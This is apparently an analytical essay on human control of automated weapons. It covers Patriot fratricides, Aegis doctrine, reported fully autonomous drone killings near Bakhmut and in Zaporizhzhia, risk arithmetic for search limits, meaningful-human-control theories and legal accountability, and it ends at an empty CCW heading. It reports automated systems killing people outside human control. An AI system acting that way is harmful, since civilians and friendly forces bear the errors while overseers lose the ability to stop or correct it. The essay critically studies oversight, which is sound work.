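The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended and very probably destroyed all of them. The board still judged Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor match for that war. Designers had intended this way of operating for heavy missile attacks, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

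About 60 Patriot units were in the region, so units could have seen friendly aircraft at most roughly 2.5 million times (60 × 41,000 flights). If the system misclassified one in a million, the expected number of errors would be two or three. No unit saw every flight, so the real error rate was probably higher, but it could still have been too low for a crew to see an error before one with serious consequences.

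The system's error rate was much higher among engagements than among all the aircraft it classified. American units made 11 engagements, and two of them were against friendly aircraft. A crew that trusted the system because it was nearly always right about aircraft should have trusted it less once it proposed to fire.

### What the Army changed

After White's death, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented another mistake, but it nearly took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile may arrive before anyone can get permission. Luckily, no more missiles came. Britain recommended that each aircrew test its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit show a warning for every kind of transponder failure.

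The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the system's classifications. It also tested a new coordination centre at battalion level because, according to reasoning Hawley quotes, "two people inside a van" could no longer handle engagements. But in the 2006 trials of upgraded software, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. When Hawley returned to the subject in 2017, training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient.

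*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. The Patriot missile system's history partly supports this. The Air Force could take away permission to fire during the war, but the Army was still struggling with software, training and careers more than a decade later.

### Patriot and Aegis

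The new coordination centre resembled the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis ships. Aegis can do almost everything Patriot can, including identifying aircraft and firing unless somebody stops it. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how much depends on the organisation using the system.

| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | One mode | Separate settings for querying transponders, assigning identities and removing false tracks |
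| Automatic firing | Default in the Army's 2002 guidance | Available, but doctrine favours human decisions |
| Crew | Two people in a battery's control van | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| Training | Routine drills and trust in the system | Warnings that identification equipment can fail |

The separate settings matter because Patriot's automatic mode was close to all or nothing. According to Hawley, engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft don't fly there, so it made sense for the computer to take over the whole engagement. An Aegis crew can let the computer query every transponder and still assign each identity by hand, which also keeps the crew familiar with the traffic. This requires a larger crew, which a ship has more room for than a van.

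More people don't guarantee a better result. The Vincennes was an Aegis ship. So was the warship that shot down the Super Hornet, since TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* identifies it as a cruiser and all American cruisers carry Aegis. The Navy manual that warns of faulty identification equipment also instructs crews to send aircraft to look at a silent contact or, if there is no time, to assume it is an enemy. A Patriot crew could have followed that rule and still fired on the silent Tornado.

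The two systems' accident rates can't be compared fairly because the systems faced different threats and traffic. The case for the Navy's approach is that it gives people more chances to catch errors and more practice at catching them. Soldiers approved the launch that killed the Tornado's crew, but in Hawley's experience, an automated system with badly trained operators is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode.

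### When the link fails

An override also needs a working link. Jamming can cut the link between an operator and a drone, and then the operator can't act in time, even after noticing the problem quickly. A force can decide beforehand whether a drone that loses contact should fly home, circle until contact returns, attack a vehicle the operator has already picked, or look for a target by itself.

If the drone looks for its own target, the last human decision comes before launch, or at the latest when the link fails. From then on, the operator's information gets older. Suppose the target area contains no civilians at launch, one civilian vehicle drives in every ten minutes on average, and the drone strikes after 20 minutes. If the vehicles arrive at random, the chance that none has arrived by then is about 14%. A video link would show the operator the new vehicles, but an operator whose link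 is jammed has to allow for them in advance.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that on jammed missions nobody can verify what a drone saw, even afterwards, and that human control becomes an illusion. That is too strong as a general claim, because the person who launches the drone still chooses the place, the time and the software. Investigators can learn something if they recover the wreckage, though it may show what the drone was looking for but not what it saw.

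### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs Aero Center, told New Scientist about what may have been the first use of fully autonomous drones to kill soldiers. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said at an event hosted by Ukraine's embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

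SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, and only then switched to "Terminator mode". They had no communications link and relied on onboard AI to find targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that at least two combatants died. Kokhanovskyy described the attack as a one-time test.

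Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and still said "if confirmed" two months after the story broke. That caution is right, because the public account rests largely on one man who sells drones. The date is also uncertain. SOFX places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which fits the fighting around Bakhmut in 2023 better than the fighting in 2024, when Russian forces were attacking Chasiv Yar.

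The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes drones set to destroy "anything" in an area. If the account is accurate, people chose the area and the moment, and the software handled everything else. Software of that kind can't protect a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender. Who was harmed depended almost entirely on who was in the area, and nobody could call the drones back if someone else walked into it.

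### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 left more evidence. It was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft, and it carried a type of small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* relays The New York Times' findings. About half a dozen drones flew together, and Ukrainian air-defence officials detected no radio traffic from any of them.

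The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that specialists found no antennas for remote control on the drone. The data on its computers was unencrypted, so the specialists could read the stored pictures of the terrain and the code listing the kinds of object the software should attack. This is good evidence that nobody could steer the drone in its last minutes, though all of it comes from the Ukrainian side.

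Accounts differ on how much the operators had decided before then:

- Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes a drone "guided entirely" by AI.
- International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* has operators sending it to the "general vicinity" of a petrol station, where it picked its own target.
- The Insider reports that they directed it towards a specific station and that the software chose the target in the final stretch.
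- Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a station.

All four accounts draw on the same investigation, so they aren't independent, and some of the differences may be careless paraphrase, but they describe different human decisions. If operators chose the tanks at one particular station, they had nearly chosen the target themselves. They left much more of that choice to the software if they sent the drone to a neighbourhood with a list of objects to attack. Most of the accounts support something in between, where people chose the station and software chose the exact aim point.

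The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It probably didn't kill anyone by mistaking them for a tank, and better image recognition wouldn't have saved them. A pilot with a live picture might have steered around the building, and a planner could have ruled out a target that the drone had to reach by flying past people's homes.

### Limits in place of an override

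When nobody can stop a weapon, its user can still limit where it searches, for how long, what it may attack and how many times. States are discussing such limits in the CCW talks. The effect of the area is easy to calculate:

expected false matches = area × civilian vehicles per square kilometre × false-match rate

Suppose a drone searches 4 square kilometres, each containing 3 civilian vehicles, and its software mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for launchers. The expected number of false matches per drone is 4 × 3 × 0.02 = 0.24. Limiting the search to 1 square kilometre reduces it to 0.06.

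Search time matters too, because new vehicles keep arriving. The table compares a quick pass over the area with an hour's search during which six more civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre. In the last row, a narrower target description cuts the error rate to 0.5%.

| Search | Civilian vehicles seen | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sq km, quick pass | 12 | 0.24 | 22% |
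| 1 sq km, quick pass | 3 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 4 sq km, one hour | 36 | 0.72 | 52% |
| 1 sq km, one hour | 9 | 0.18 | 17% |
| 4 sq km, quick pass, narrower description | 12 | 0.06 | 6% |

These invented figures count each vehicle once. If the software looks at the same lorry five times, with an independent 2% risk of a false match each time, the chance of at least one false match rises to almost 10%. Testers therefore need to measure errors per vehicle over a whole flight, because an error rate for single pictures would make the drone look much safer than it is.

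A narrower target description would have helped the Tornado, whose flight path met very broad criteria. The drawback is that a drone that attacks only one model of launcher will not attack another model parked beside it.

Limiting the number of engagements caps the damage but doesn't make a strike more accurate. A drone that can attack only once might examine vehicles in random order and attack the first one its software identifies as a launcher. If a launcher is among the 12 civilian vehicles and the software recognises it 90% of the time, the drone has about a 12% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. If the launcher has already left, that chance rises to 22%, because the drone keeps searching through the civilian vehicles. A short time limit helps because fewer civilians arrive during the search and the target is less likely to have left.

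Ten drones, each searching a separate area of 4 square kilometres, would produce an expected 2.4 false matches in total. If they shared one area and ran identical software, they might all attack the same lorry, which would be safer for the other drivers but would mean that the drones couldn't check one another.

All these limits depend on the drone calculating its position accurately, and jamming often disrupts satellite navigation along with the operator's link. If the position may be wrong by 200 metres, a planner who sets a search area of 1 square kilometre has to consider the people in nearly 2 square kilometres. The estimate of civilian traffic can also be wrong. An operator with a working link can correct such mistakes during the flight, so limits are a poorer form of control than an override wherever an override would have worked. The case for limits is strongest for targets such as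 radars in empty country, where even a large error would endanger few civilians.

### Switching itself off

A time limit works only if it takes effect without a further command. The CCW's 1996 rules for mines scattered by aircraft or artillery set numerical standards for this. At most 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and each needs a backup that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail up to once in 100 times and still meet that limit (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001), but a faulty part shared by both could make them fail together.

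A drone needs to stop much sooner, perhaps after 20 minutes, but designers can use the same principle. A drone is safer if it stays armed only while its clock, position and height are all within limits than if it stays armed until a signal disarms it. A broken sensor then disarms it. The enemy can do the same by jamming its navigation, so some attacks will fail, but that seems acceptable in a town. A disarmed drone can still crash, and if its warhead is intact, it remains dangerous to whoever finds it.

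### Weapons that go on learning

These calculations assume that the error rate in the air matches the one testers measured. Most AI systems are static, meaning they stop learning after training on a fixed set of data, but others could keep learning in combat. Areej, writing in Homeland Security Newswire, argues that approval of such a weapon may lose its meaning, because the version that testers certified no longer exists. An enemy could also feed it misleading examples. She notes that neither the Bakhmut drones nor the one in Zaporizhzhia is a known case of this.

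Suppose a drone learns from a week of attacks on launchers disguised as lorries, and its false-match rate increases from 2% to 10%. In the search of 4 square kilometres, the expected number of false matches rises from 0.24 to 1.2. The commander who approved that area did the calculation correctly but used the outdated 2% rate.

Areej recommends limits on where and when such weapons may operate, continuous monitoring and a reliable way to deactivate them. Monitoring won't help when a drone flies without a communications link. A simpler rule would be to stop all learning before launch. Developers could still train a new version on the flight recordings and test it before anyone flies it. To be 95% sure that its false-match rate is below 2%, they would need to test it on about 150 civilian vehicles without a single error. They can use stored pictures, as long as they resemble the place where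 the drone will fly next.

If a force insists on using weapons that learn in flight, a separate computer that the learning software can't change should enforce the limits on where and for how long they operate. The software might still get worse at telling lorries from launchers, but it couldn't extend those limits.

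## What meaningful human control requires, and who answers for errors

Suppose a decision-support system marks a vehicle in a farmyard as a missile launcher, with a score of 92%. An analyst glances at the still picture beside the label and passes the nomination on. The approving officer spends two minutes on it, completes the three checks that the headquarters' written procedure requires (the coordinates, the no-strike list and the estimate of civilian harm), and approves the strike. The vehicle is a lorry carrying irrigation pipes, and the strike kills the farmer and his son.

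The drone's video showed the pipes clearly, and the officer could have watched it in about four minutes. The software's developers knew from tests that it often mistook lorries with long loads for launchers, but nobody sent their report to the headquarters. The officer's training didn't cover the software's mistakes either.

A person approved this attack, so there was a human in the loop. Campaigners, defence analysts and philosophers disagree about what else meaningful human control requires.

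### Information, action and accountability

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36. The British government had promised that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 doctrine note from its defence ministry said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors was "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system applied the law properly. Article 36 replied that somebody sets a few parameters for every weapon, so a promise of human control means little until the government says how much control it has in mind.

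Article 36 set three requirements for each individual attack, which may include several targets. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why the particular object was suggested as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

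Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, later reduced the idea to two premises for diplomats. The first is that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer says to, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control.

The farmyard strike fails the first of the three requirements. The officer took a positive action and may have to answer for it, but a label and a score don't explain why the software picked this vehicle. If the screen had shown the video and the features that led to the label, the strike would probably have met the requirements, even if the officer had made the same mistake.

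### A standard based on existing practice

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that some campaigners were asking for a kind of control that soldiers have hardly ever had. One group wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort every attack quickly. But armies have fought without full awareness since the catapult, and they could not stop a rock after launching it. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet most people would still say that the pilot controls the missile.

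Horowitz and Scharre looked at how armed forces use weapons today and identified three components of meaningful human control. First, people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Third, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give people effective control. To show what the first component excludes, Horowitz and Scharre imagine a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. This person fires the weapon but doesn't have meaningful control over it.

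Under this standard, officers may rely on colleagues' work, though not blindly. The farmyard officer relied on an analyst and checked three other things, which is more than reacting to a light. Whether that made the decision "informed" is arguable. The clearer failure is in training, because the officer didn't know that long loads confuse the software. An army applying this standard would therefore improve its training, whereas one applying Article 36's standard would improve the screen first.

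In a statement to the 2015 CCW meeting, CNAS (2015), the Washington think tank that published the paper, offered the three components as an account of how people control existing weapons. It left open whether states needed the concept of meaningful human control at all.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start by asking what makes a person responsible for an action. They adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may know that a person in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside, so the process doesn't respond to reasons well enough. A brainwashed person's process may respond to reasons, but it isn't their own.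 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machines, screens and organisations that people act through as part of the process.

Their first condition, tracking, requires the system as a whole to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an action, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If children are at the target, the system must report them, and it must be one that would not have reported them had they been absent. This test, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, rules out software that is right by luck. One image classifier appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

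Tracking needs only enough reliability for the purpose, so one wrong strike doesn't prove that it failed. It did fail in the farmyard, where the officer had reason to strike launchers and spare lorries, but the software responded to long loads, the analyst saw only the same still picture, and the procedure didn't call for the video. Most lorries carrying pipes would have passed these checks as launchers. If the software had confused a lorry with a launcher only once in 10,000 cases, the same deaths might have been an accident in a system that people controlled.

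The reasons a system tracks may be those of designers or lawmakers rather than the operator's, and they don't have to be good. On this account, a commander who knows that a weapon can't tell soldiers from civilians, and uses it anyway to win a battle, has it under meaningful human control. The attack is then a deliberate crime, and the commander is clearly to blame for it.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be "in the position to understand," what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A person can be responsible because of an earlier choice, as a drunk driver who was in no state to drive safely is responsible for having chosen to start drinking. Users therefore have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought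 to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

Nobody in the farmyard case meets the whole condition. The developers understood the software's weakness but assumed officers would catch the mistakes. The officer accepted responsibility for the strike but overestimated the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost exactly this split between programmers and commanders and call the result a responsibility gap. Watching the video would have saved the farmer, but the officer still wouldn't have known about the weakness the next time the software assessed a target.

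The phrase "in the position to understand" is a weak point. If the developers' warning had been on page 140 of a manual on the officer's desk, a lawyer could argue that the officer was in a position to understand it, and the gap would be closed only formally. An army that took tracing seriously would test whether its officers can say when the software fails.

### Control across the whole targeting process

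*Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019) argues that the debate focuses too narrowly on one operator and one weapon, because armed forces exercise control through the whole targeting process. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on a planned target may know little about the target and never see it. Analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders have already made most of the decisions, so the pilot's knowledge is a poor measure of human control over the attack.

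On this view, the officer's two minutes matter less than what happened earlier. If analysts had spent a day confirming the launcher from independent sources, two minutes could have been plenty. In fact the only earlier check was a glance at the same picture, so the whole process was weak too. Ekelhof describes real targeting better than anyone who concentrates on the person giving final approval. But spreading control over many people makes that control easy to claim and hard to measure, as the several stages of review for the school in Minab suggest.

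According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks commanders who properly follow NATO's targeting procedure keep enough control over autonomous weapons, even with no operator involved at the moment of attack. The two agree with him that people can control something from a distance, but reply that a procedure can't make commanders understand the weapon. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists six things a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including how easily the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could deactivate it at once.

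The table applies each standard to the farmyard strike.

| Standard | Did people control the strike? | Most useful change |
|---|---|---|
| Information, action, accountability | No, because the officer didn't know why the software chose the lorry | Show the video and the reasons for the label |
| Informed decision, testing, training | Doubtful, because the officer didn't know the software's weakness | Train officers on known errors |
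| Tracking and tracing | No, on both conditions | Correct the error and tell the responsible officer what remains |
| Control across the whole process | Too little, because no stage had an independent check | Add one before the file reaches the officer |
| Following the targeting procedure | Yes, if the procedure was adequate | Require the video in the procedure |

### Is the phrase too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition, "meaningful human control" could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that only shifts the argument to the word "meaningful". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that people were also using the term without saying whether humans should control the weapon, its most important functions or each individual attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini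 write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that states agree only that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force.

Defenders can fairly reply that the law of war already relies on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", and that the American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no clearer. But military manuals and courts have had decades to work out what the older words mean in particular cases. A vague principle may be a reasonable place to start negotiating, but it is a poor basis for assuring the public, because an army could truthfully say that it controlled the farmyard strike under the last standard in the table while failing most of the others.

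### A signature without control

An officer's signature approving a strike may hide how little that officer decided. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) dispute the common view that decision-support software merely assists people. Using the reported Israeli systems in Gaza as a case study, they argue that such software increasingly helps to identify, select and nominate targets, and can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences.

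Dorsey, Bo and colleagues explain, in a joint submission to the UN with two other academics, how that can happen while a person still approves every target. The software determines what the reviewer sees and how quickly the next case arrives, so it shapes the review that is supposed to correct it. They also warn that government officials tend to treat mistakes in the software's output as tolerable because a human will catch them, and so pay less attention to whether the human can. Autonomous weapons have had their own UN talks for more than a decade, but decision-support systems have no comparable forum.

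Dorsey and colleagues say that human control over these systems is "frequently superficial". The public evidence doesn't support "frequently", because nobody has counted the cases and the Israeli army disputes much of the reporting from Gaza. Their explanation is still convincing, because it fits the experiments on automation bias and doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith.

Armed forces often answer that a nomination passes through several layers of review, which is a good answer when the layers use different evidence. Supporters of meaningful human control answer instead that they chose the word "meaningful" precisely to exclude empty approvals. But then an army can't use the approval as proof that it meets the standard. It would have to show, for example, how often its reviewers reject nominations and whether they catch planted errors.

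### When human control adds errors

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could one day follow the law of war better than soldiers, partly because they feel neither fear nor anger. Others argue, in the ICRC's summary, that software that only advises can also help people comply with the law and reduce the risk to civilians, through faster and more complex analysis. If these arguments are right, requiring human approval might lead to more deaths.

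Which mistakes a human can add to the software's depends on what the human is allowed to do. An officer who can only accept or refuse the strikes the software proposes can't add a wrong one, but can block a correct strike on a launcher, which may also lead to deaths if the launcher then fires. An officer who can order a strike that contradicts the software's assessment can add wrong strikes.

Human review can also do harm indirectly, by making commanders less careful about the software. Take a hypothetical case in which the software nominates 1,000 targets. Without a reviewer, the commander would insist on a strict threshold, and 20 nominations would be wrong. With a reviewer, the commander accepts a looser threshold, and 100 are wrong. The reviewer catches 60 of them, so 40 wrong strikes go ahead instead of 20. If the commander had kept the strict threshold and the reviewer had caught the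 same share of errors, only eight would have gone ahead. An army could prevent this problem by committing to a threshold before deciding who will review the results.

Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, doubt that advisory systems improve compliance in practice, citing reports that systems built to generate many targets contributed to greater civilian harm in Gaza. These reports are evidence against fast targeting with hurried review, but they don't show whether careful officers make fewer errors than good software. No armed force seems to have published a comparison.

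Article 36 has a reply that doesn't depend on error rates. It argues that deciding how much civilian harm is excessive calls for a moral judgment, and that rules on such matters have authority because people who could break them choose to comply. Anyone who accepts this argument should also accept that if a machine did kill fewer civilians, keeping the decision with people would mean more civilian deaths. For now the choice is hypothetical, because there is no public evidence that any machine does better than people in a town.

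### Whether existing law is enough

In 2013 the British government opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient. Horowitz and Scharre describe two schools of thought on this question. One sees meaningful human control as a way of designing and using weapons so that people can follow the existing rules. The other sees it as an additional rule, so an attack without it would be illegal even if it broke no other law.

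Article 36 argued that if the British government believed the law already banned fully autonomous weapons, it would lose little by supporting a treaty that said so, and that if it believed the law allowed them, the law had a gap. This is a good argument against a government that has promised never to use such weapons, but it won't persuade one that wants to keep the option. A carelessly worded rule might also have banned defensive systems that could fire under human supervision without separate approval for each shot, which at least 30 countries had in 2015.

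Existing law applies to the farmyard strike, whichever school is right. How well it works there depends on what it required the officer to check, how a court would judge the officer's mistake, and when a superior is liable for it.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires officers to do everything feasible to verify a target. An automated assessment can help them meet that duty but doesn't replace it. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of such software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. In the farmyard example, these roughly mean deciding that launchers are lawful targets, deciding that this vehicle is a launcher, and making sure the bomb goes to the right vehicle. The officer's coordinate check covered only the last of these, but the mistake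 was in the classification, which the procedure left almost entirely to the software.

Several experts doubt that anyone can take the legally required precautions in a very short review. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), a survey of legal opinion from West Point, includes an earlier argument by Bo and Dorsey that people need time to examine a target closely to take these precautions, with or without AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible.

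An army's lawyer could argue that there was no time for the check, so it wasn't feasible and nobody broke the law by skipping it. Whether that argument succeeds should depend on what caused the hurry. If a launcher is about to fire on a city, two minutes may be all the officer has. But the lorry was parked, and the officer was in a hurry only because the headquarters had chosen to process so many nominations. A commander shouldn't be able to reduce a legal duty by giving officers too many nominations to check. Watching the video for four minutes was feasible, and following the written procedure doesn't excuse skipping it. Much of the fault lies with the people who wrote a procedure without that step, since the duty also binds those who plan attacks.

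The protocol also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not a military target. The United States never ratified the protocol, but in 2023 the Pentagon added a broad presumption of this kind to its law-of-war manual. Neither text specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption, but an officer who knows that only one flag in six was correct last week can hardly claim to have no doubt.

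### What a reasonable commander would have done

Courts judge commanders on the information they had at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had wrongly expected a Soviet advance there, but the tribunal accepted that he could honestly have believed it was coming.

Later judges required more than an honest belief. In the Galić case of 2003, about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". That test was for proportionality, but lawyers commonly judge precautions by a similar standard. The officer's sincere belief about the launcher would therefore not be enough. The video was available, and a reasonable officer with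 no urgent reason to strike would have opened it. The developers' test report wasn't available to the officer, so a court should not blame the officer for not knowing what it said.

AI may change what counts as a reasonable targeting decision. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI is making the law of targeting more mechanical and more objective. An officer who refused a target with a 92% score might then have to justify the refusal. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that overreliance on computation could displace the judgment that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. The concern is greater for proportionality than for identification, because testers can check whether the software was right that a vehicle was a lorry, but they have no agreed standard for how many civilian deaths are excessive.

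### When a mistake becomes a crime

A failure to verify a target can break the law without being a crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and an officer who honestly mistakes a lorry for a launcher doesn't intend to attack a civilian. The Yugoslavia tribunal also accepted recklessness, so an officer who approved the system's flags knowing that most were wrong would face a greater risk of conviction there.

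The same distinction arises without AI. In October 2015, an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. According to the US military's inquiry, the crew believed they were attacking a different building, which the Taliban had seized. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because in its view an unintentional attack was not a war crime.

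Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes committed by people under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them punished. The Yugoslavia tribunal used a narrower test, "had reason to know", which required that the commander had at least some alarming information available. If the general in charge of the farmyard headquarters has an audit showing that officers knowingly approve bad nominations, that general is on notice under either test. A general who never orders an audit is more likely to be liable under "should have known" than under the tribunal's test.

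However, command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If the officer made an honest mistake, there is no such crime, and software can't commit one. The general would be liable only for his own acts, such as introducing the procedure knowing it would lead to attacks on civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that a commander is unlikely to face prosecution when an autonomous weapon kills unforeseeably and out of sight. He is probably right about international criminal courts, but armies can punish negligence as a disciplinary matter. A state can also owe compensation for an unlawful attack without proof that any individual intended it.

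He also wants companies to be liable for the systems they build, but American law gives them considerable protection. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 *Boyle* decision, a contractor can avoid many lawsuits over the design of military equipment if the government approved the design, the contractor followed it, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The warning requirement gives the farmyard developers a reason to report the problem with long loads to the Pentagon, but not to make sure that the warning reaches the officers who need it.

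### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Philosophers worry about a more basic problem than the difficulty of proving intent, which is whether anyone can fairly answer for the deaths a weapon causes. Sparrow (2007), in an article also called *Killer Robots*, argues that it is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can. The programmers can't fairly take the blame if the machine learns and makes choices they couldn't predict, especially if they warned of this. The commander can't either, because the orders didn't determine whom the machine would attack. Nobody can punish the machine in any real sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using weapons that choose whom to attack in this way is unethical.

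One reply is that a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon near a village is responsible for taking that risk, just as a drunk driver is responsible for drinking. Sparrow would answer that this holds the commander responsible for whatever the machine chooses, which is unfair if the choice is really the machine's. The reply works better for existing weapons, because their users can know the error rate even when they can't predict the next error.

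Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think a weapon should be judged by whether it distributes risk fairly, not by whether someone can be held responsible for its errors. Regulators can address this by limiting how often the weapon may fail. Engineers accept that a well-built bridge has a small chance of collapsing, and if it does, there may be nobody to blame. The argument is persuasive about rare accidents, but the people who use a bridge also benefit from it, whereas the farmer bore the risk for an army that may not have been his own, so much depends on what counts as fair.

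Sparrow wrote about machines far more independent than a system that advises an officer. The farmyard case shows that a gap can arise even without such a machine, because one person knows about the weakness and another accepts the responsibility. An army can close that kind of gap by telling the second person what the first one knows. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) points out that responsibility may also exist in law but not in morality, or the other way round. The state may pay the farmer's family even if no individual deserves much blame.

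### Elish's moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice doing so. Much of the criticism afterwards fell on them.

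The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that the two problems can occur together. Horowitz and Scharre cite them as a real example of a possible accountability gap, yet an Army board recommended reprimanding one officer. A reprimand like that can satisfy the demand for a culprit without making the people who designed the software and the training explain their part.

Critics can fairly respond that the nearest human is sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors didn't charge the company. Her job was to watch the road, and she could have done it. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's weak safety practices, including poor supervision of its drivers, so both she and the company can be responsible.

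People check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result, as volunteers did in the automation experiments. An army that never blamed the approving officer might get even shorter reviews. This supports holding officers accountable only for what they could have done with the knowledge, time and authority they had. Armed forces also often make the opposite mistake and punish nobody, as the US Navy did over the Vincennes.

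The farmyard officer deserves some of the blame, having had the authority to wait and the ability to open the video. Whoever kept the test report from the headquarters deserves more, as does the general who approved a procedure that left out the video. Most of the blame would be the general's if he had received the report and changed nothing, or the officer's if the officer had received it and still skipped the video. If nobody had ever tested the software on lorries with long loads, the officials who put it into service would be most responsible. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to find out who received the test report and when.

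## International talks on rules for human control

No treaty specifies how much control people must keep over an attack that software helps to plan or carry out. Since 2014, states have been trying to agree on rules for one part of the problem, weapons that choose their own targets. They meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), following a 2013 decision to hold informal expert meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In November 2026, they extended the talks by two years.

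### How the CCW works

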